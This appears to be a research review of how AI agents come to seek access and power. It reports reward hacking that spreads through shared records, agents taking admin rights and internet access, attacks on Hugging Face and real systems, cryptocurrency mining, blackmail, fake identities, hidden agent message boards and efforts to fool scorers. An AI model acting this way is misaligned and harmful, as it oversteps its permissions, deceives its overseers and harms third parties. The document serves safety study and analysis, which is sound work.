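Votes and attention are forms of influence, but the models had no way to use them because each episode ended once a campaign statement won or lost. If a winning candidate's model had received a larger budget for its next campaign, winning votes would have widened its later options. The experiment is about dishonesty as a by-product of competition, and it does not show whether this kind of training would make a model seek influence as a means to something else.

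### Cheating in a shared record

Agents that can see one another's work can influence each other without trying to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid did not train the models further, so any change in behaviour came from what an agent read.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong result, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete properly. An agent could solve the problem and fail a test, report the fault, or cheat to pass every test.

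When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate's work had appeared in the shared record. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents shown that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not shown the sentence.

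Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. Vaid considers two explanations, that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that it shows other agents how to pass. Both are probably right, because changing only the cheat's label had a large effect and many agents copied even a rejected cheat.

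Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating grew from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, a chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference. One honest warning reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18.

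The habit depended mostly on seeing the earlier work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

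These experiments matter for training because a shared record can make rare behaviour common. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding a trick, the chance that at least one of 256 agents finds it is about 92%. Agents training alone would rarely produce the trick, but a team that copied it could produce it often enough for selection to act on it. The experiments are not about power-seeking, since cheating gave the agent no money, access or protection, but a shared record would have the same effect on a trick that gained access.

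### Environments that penalise instrumental action

Developers can also use a rich environment to train agents against unwanted behaviour. For the MACHIAVELLI games, Pan and colleagues designed an agent with an "artificial conscience", a classifier that lowers the estimated value of harmful or power-seeking choices during training. In a comparison by Mujtaba and colleagues, this agent kept 93% of the ordinary trained agent's points while its power score fell from 164 to 106. This removed about nine tenths of the increase over random play, so most of the extra power was probably not essential for earning points. The milder version of Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which adjusts choices after training, reduced the power score to 96 but lost nearly half the points.

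Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded good behaviour directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about irreversible harm and protection of human agency. A language model generated difficult conversations that tested these traits in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. It also generated criteria for judging the replies. In one engineering example, a user wants to update the software on a fleet of warehouse robots within 50 minutes so their lights look brighter for a visitor, and a good reply suggests a less risky alternative.

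These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix. A comparison model used only the standard mix, with the same amount of computation. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its scores across all 53 were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The improvements included the MACHIAVELLI games.

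In a more demanding version, all the added conversations were about health. This model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, which included one for blackmail and one for cheating on impossible coding tasks. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another control used the original mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It brought no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. So the benefit came from what the developer rewarded and not just from the subject of the conversations.

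This is some of the best evidence that a small part of training can change behaviour well outside the tasks it covers. It is less direct evidence about power-seeking, because the added training consisted of conversations. A model could learn to recommend caution to a user without learning to leave a password alone. The improvement on tests with tools makes this less likely, though the model might have learned to recognise what graders of alignment tests look for. OpenAI says the traits are a starting point for research, not an answer to which values AI should have.

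Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by teaching models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while a second model's fell by 0.36. The second model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection.

OpenAI didn't publish its data or environments, so outside researchers had to build their own. Samyani and Jozdien reported in *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026) that the main results held up on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They used 100 steps of GRPO with 32 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt, or 51,200 attempts. The model improved on the traits in areas it hadn't trained on, did better on alignment tests, and became harder to push into bad behaviour with a harmful persona.

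The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Inkling 2 Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their generated conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. Both explanations are reasonable, and harder conversations and tests could check them. But the method may also work well only on some models, so until someone runs those checks, developers can't assume that adding good examples would offset an incentive elsewhere in training.

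### Goals that end with the episode

Even in a rich environment, a model has less reason to gain lasting power if it cares only about the current episode. For example, the password takes 20 steps to find and saves two steps on each later task. If only one task remains before the reward, finding it takes more steps than it saves. But if the model also cares about a hundred later episodes on the same server, the password saves 200 steps, so the model has a reason to find it.

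For this argument, Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. One transcript can therefore contain two episodes, for example if a model completes a task and then gets a separate reward for honestly confessing any cheating. An episode can also span several transcripts, for example if a main agent and its sub-agents are all rewarded for the same final outcome.

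An agent rewarded for building a single piece of software probably can't take control of anything important before its reward arrives. But if it treats months of work at a company as one episode, it has more time to benefit from power. Longer tasks therefore weaken the protection that short-term goals provide. Agents with short-term goals could also cooperate across episodes, and even an agent that cared only about the current episode might seize control of its own reward if it found a way.

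Such an agent should at least be easier to detect than one with long-term goals. It gains nothing from being deployed later, so it has little reason to hide its motives for the sake of future episodes. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside an isolated container. A model seeking immediate reward would presumably set its reward to the maximum. The test could fail if the model didn't believe the offer, and training on the results might teach the model to distrust such offers.

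Researchers disagree about whether training will keep models' goals this short-term. One reason to expect longer-term goals is that training text usually treats an AI system as a single character with one name, and developers reinforce this when they train a consistent personality. A model that learned to pursue reward might therefore pursue it for every copy of itself, including copies in later episodes. In one transcript, a model asked to write instructions for a cheating detector reasoned about how to make them weak, although the detector would never judge that episode. The example is suggestive, but researchers had deliberately made this model prone to reward hacking.

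Math training does almost nothing to determine whether a model wants reward only now or for all its future copies, because both kinds of model would give the same answers. When episodes are isolated, selection favors one over the other only if thinking about the future wastes tokens or causes mistakes.

Environments in which episodes affect one another can separate these goals. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task and then gets a separate reward for confessing. Its confession may lead the developer to fix the loophole, which would reduce the reward that later copies of the model get. Training would favour a model that cares only about its current reward, because that model would confess. If several agents work on one codebase but each is rewarded only for its own part, an agent that spends time helping another lowers its own reward. Giving the whole team a single shared reward would remove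 this pressure.

A model with longer-term goals could still survive such training by confessing whenever it had to and waiting for a better chance, though this takes more skill than wanting reward now. Redwood Research argues that reasoning of the form "seek reward only because it serves a later goal" may fade if the model never needs it during training. The change from longer-term goals to wanting reward now may also be small, since both aim at reward and differ mainly in whose reward counts. Training could therefore make a model's goals shorter-term fairly easily, but for the same reason they could become longer-term again once the model is in use.

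Penalising visible reward-seeking might make matters worse by favouring what Redwood Research calls influence-seekers, which will give up reward now to keep shaping the model's later behaviour. An influence-seeking model would have reason to behave well in every environment it thought was a test, including those developers had built to penalise power-seeking.

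## Cases in which agents took access or resources they were not given

Developers and testers have reported several cases of agents taking access or computing power that nobody had given them. The table lists whether each case happened in training or in testing, along with three other details that affect what the case shows. The distinction between training and testing matters because a test normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can reveal a tendency but not create one.

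| Case | Training or testing? | Did the action help with the task? | Could reward have reinforced it? | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 gained access to its host machine (2024) | Testing | Yes | No | Ordinary troubleshooting |
| ROME mined cryptocurrency (reported 2025) | Training | No | Only if it happened to accompany success | Imitation, or software with hidden functions |
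| OpenAI's agents took administrator rights and internet access (from May 2026) | Training | Yes, in some cases | Yes | Growing skill |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data (July 2026) | Testing | No, but the agents expected it to | No | Agents copying one another |
| Claude models entered real systems (reported July 2026) | Testing | Unclear | No | Confusion about what was real |
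| Agents targeted real people in a UK government test (July 2026) | Testing | No, the most serious attempts failed | No | A misleading prompt |

### o1 and the broken exercise

Before releasing o1 in 2024, OpenAI gave it a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from another program. The program had failed to start, so the exercise was impossible as designed. The model gained access to the machine hosting the exercise and got the text from there.

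OpenAI saw key elements of instrumental convergence and power-seeking in this behaviour, because the model gathered more resources when it couldn't reach its goal by the expected route. OpenAI also called the behaviour benign and within the range of normal troubleshooting. Both descriptions seem fair, since an engineer who found the program down might also have looked for a way to restart it. The test did not train the model, but the same success in training would probably have earned full reward.

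### ROME's mining

ROME is a coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. According to its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the team trained it by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, using software intended to provide secure sandboxes. During training, ROME diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining and opened a connection to an outside machine, though its tasks required neither.

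The report calls these actions "instrumental side effects", but "side effects" is easier to defend than "instrumental". If mining did nothing for the coding tasks, it wasn't instrumental to them. It could still have served some other goal, because money is useful for many purposes, but only if the agent could keep the cryptocurrency and spend it later. An agent normally can't do that if its sandbox disappears at the end of the episode.

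A reward for working code gives no direct incentive to mine cryptocurrency, and mining might slow the work down. Training could still have reinforced it by accident, because a method like GRPO gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit. To check this, researchers would need to compare how often mining appeared in successful and failed attempts, and whether it became more common during the run.

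Imitation is another possible explanation, because public text contains many accounts of people running mining software on other people's servers. ROME could also, in principle, have run a package that contained a miner, without any aim of its own. Readers should be able to distinguish these explanations from a log of its commands and reasoning. ROME is still an important case because the behaviour appeared during training and had no obvious connection to the task.

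### OpenAI's training runs

The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face incident had also appeared in training. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, in an environment with no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet. Four days later, an agent in another run left a note in a shared service, asking any other agent that found a missing file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had used information from it to gain internet access.

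In two training tasks, agents received a positive reward after taking access they had not been given. In one, an agent had to publish a post on an imitation social media site, and the post had to show a particular time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent gained administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. In the other, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it.

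OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used, but GRPO shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose only one of 16 attempts at the social media task gains administrator rights and succeeds. That attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, while the other 15 get −0.26 each, including any that stopped and reported the problem. If the interface had worked and all 16 attempts had succeeded without extra access, every advantage would have been zero. Training on a task that is impossible without extra access can therefore strongly reward an agent for taking that access, even if the developer never intended it.

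OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs for the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident. During the part of the run that OpenAI examined, agents increasingly probed infrastructure that was out of bounds. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

This is the best evidence in these cases that training increased instrumental action. Administrator rights would be useful for many different goals, unlike an edit to a single test. But the increase could partly reflect growing skill, and OpenAI describes no comparison run without the faulty tasks. The evidence also comes from agentic environments. A program could check the outcome of the social media task, but the agent had a computer to work on, which a model counting the divisors of 360 does not have.

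### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, with some safeguards switched off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained for persistence and teamwork, among other abilities. Agents reached the internet and, between July 11 and 13, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code in 41 worker processes on its servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model was responsible for most of this activity.

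The research model was trained while agents had the accidental message board and internet access. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model in the test. The test could show behaviour that training had already reinforced, though it couldn't reinforce that behaviour further.

Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. The 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Agents were more likely to join the board when they had longer to reason.

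Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that more of them mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

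The agents had already worked out the answers the scorer expected, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI did not check this, so an agent could have passed by simply submitting its answer. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore didn't help with the task.

The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the incident. They found it often unreliable and too ready to accept the agents' point of view. They didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

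### Claude and the open internet

Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model were among the models that gained unauthorised access to real systems in Anthropic's July incidents. The models didn't have to escape their environment, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

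The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, so it had some reason to think that the systems it found were simulated. One fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic suspects that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, which it calls motivated reasoning, and that they were reckless in pursuing a narrow goal. Confusion explains this case better than the Hugging Face case, where agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. But confusion only partly excuses the models, because a careful agent that wasn't sure would have stopped.

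The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks and deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

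In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used, so the ten runs weren't fully independent.

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information needed for the intended solution, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it isn't sure when they understood their actions were real.

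### Finishing the task, or appearing to

The simplest explanation for most of these cases is that an agent was trying to finish a narrow task and took whatever seemed likely to help. This explanation fits the cases of o1 and the agent that changed the time on a post. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. A strong desire for access for its own sake would probably not weaken so easily, although a model that had this desire but held back might show the same drop.

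Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that overstepping on difficult tasks is part of a broader pattern of "apparent-success-seeking", in which an AI tries to look as if it has performed well. This describes the Hugging Face agents better, because many of them believed their tasks were impossible and worked for days to make a false solution look convincing.

Some agents risked or ended their own runs to collect information about the scorer for the others. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to a final experiment after others urged it to sacrifice its run. An agent concerned only with its own score or survival would have had little reason to do this. Training to work in teams may have taught the model to treat the group's success as part of its task, but Wijk and colleagues didn't test this.

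### Persistence learned from hard tasks

Agents may keep looking for another route because training has rewarded them for it. This would explain where the tendency came from but not what the agent was trying to achieve, so the agent could still have wanted to finish a narrow task. OpenAI's training records support this explanation, and Anthropic has tested a closely related idea experimentally.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real reinforcement learning environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less.

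This experiment compares a model before and after training, so it is stronger evidence about the effect of training than any of the incidents. It suggests that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to take access to succeed. But all 80 environments were vulnerable, a much larger share than in an ordinary training mix. Another language model also simulated the results of every command, so the trained model may have noticed that the environment wasn't real. Anthropic thinks flawed environments contributed to its own incidents but doesn't consider them the only cause.

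### Imitation of human text

Claude showed a different kind of misbehaviour in earlier tests, where it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic believes this originally came from internet text its models learned from, which portrayed AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

Similar text could have given agents the idea of mining cryptocurrency or forming a secret collective. But it can't easily explain why out-of-bounds probing increased during OpenAI's training run, because the model had learned from that text before the run began. The model may have picked up the idea from text, and reward may then have made the behaviour more common.

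### Misguided power-seeking

Taylor's *Misguided power-seeking*, published in November 2026, describes agents that seek power without a workable plan for using it. ROME's mining may be an example, since ROME gathered something of general value but had no apparent way to benefit from it. But imitation or a hidden miner could also explain the mining, so classifying it as misguided power-seeking would require evidence that ROME was trying to gain money or computing power.

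The attack on Hugging Face was certainly misguided, and agents often had no clear idea how it would help. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each agent. By this classification, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Some agents hoped to use Hugging Face's systems to change the programs they had to attack, but they found no connection between those systems and the programs.

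Even so, 97 of the 100 showed an interest in the scorer. They did something useless because they misunderstood how the scorer worked, and we don't have to assume they wanted power to explain it. These agents are well described as misguided, and only partly as power-seeking.

None of the incidents was set up to distinguish between these explanations. A test that included an administrator password the agent did not need would help. An agent that only wants to finish its task should leave the password alone if the task is easy. One that has learned persistence should look for it mainly when the expected route fails. If the behaviour comes from imitation, it should depend heavily on how the scenario is worded. A misguided power-seeker might take the password even on an easy task and then do nothing useful with it.

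### Incidents without a denominator

None of these reports gives the number of opportunities that agents noticed and declined, so they can't show how often agents take the opportunities they notice. The Hugging Face case comes closest, because of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and these 533 had already found an unauthorised message board where most of the discussion was about cheating. They were also mostly copies of one model reading the same messages, so their decisions are much less evidence than 533 independent ones would be.

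A few agents did hold back. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another continued the attack but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Wijk and colleagues found these cases by searching transcripts for particular kinds of reasoning, so nobody knows how many other agents saw an opportunity and ignored it without comment.

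AISI's figures don't show how often an agent oversteps when it notices an opportunity. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, but each run had an open internet connection, so the agent may have noticed hundreds of opportunities or very few. A run with one violation could therefore come from an agent that takes nearly every opportunity or from one that takes hardly any.

OpenAI's training records could provide a better count. Researchers could take every task in which a tool failed and compare how often agents looked for other access with how often they reported the failure. The same records for tasks in which every tool worked would show how often agents took access they didn't need. If agents also did this more often as training went on, a desire to finish difficult tasks would not be enough to explain the behaviour.
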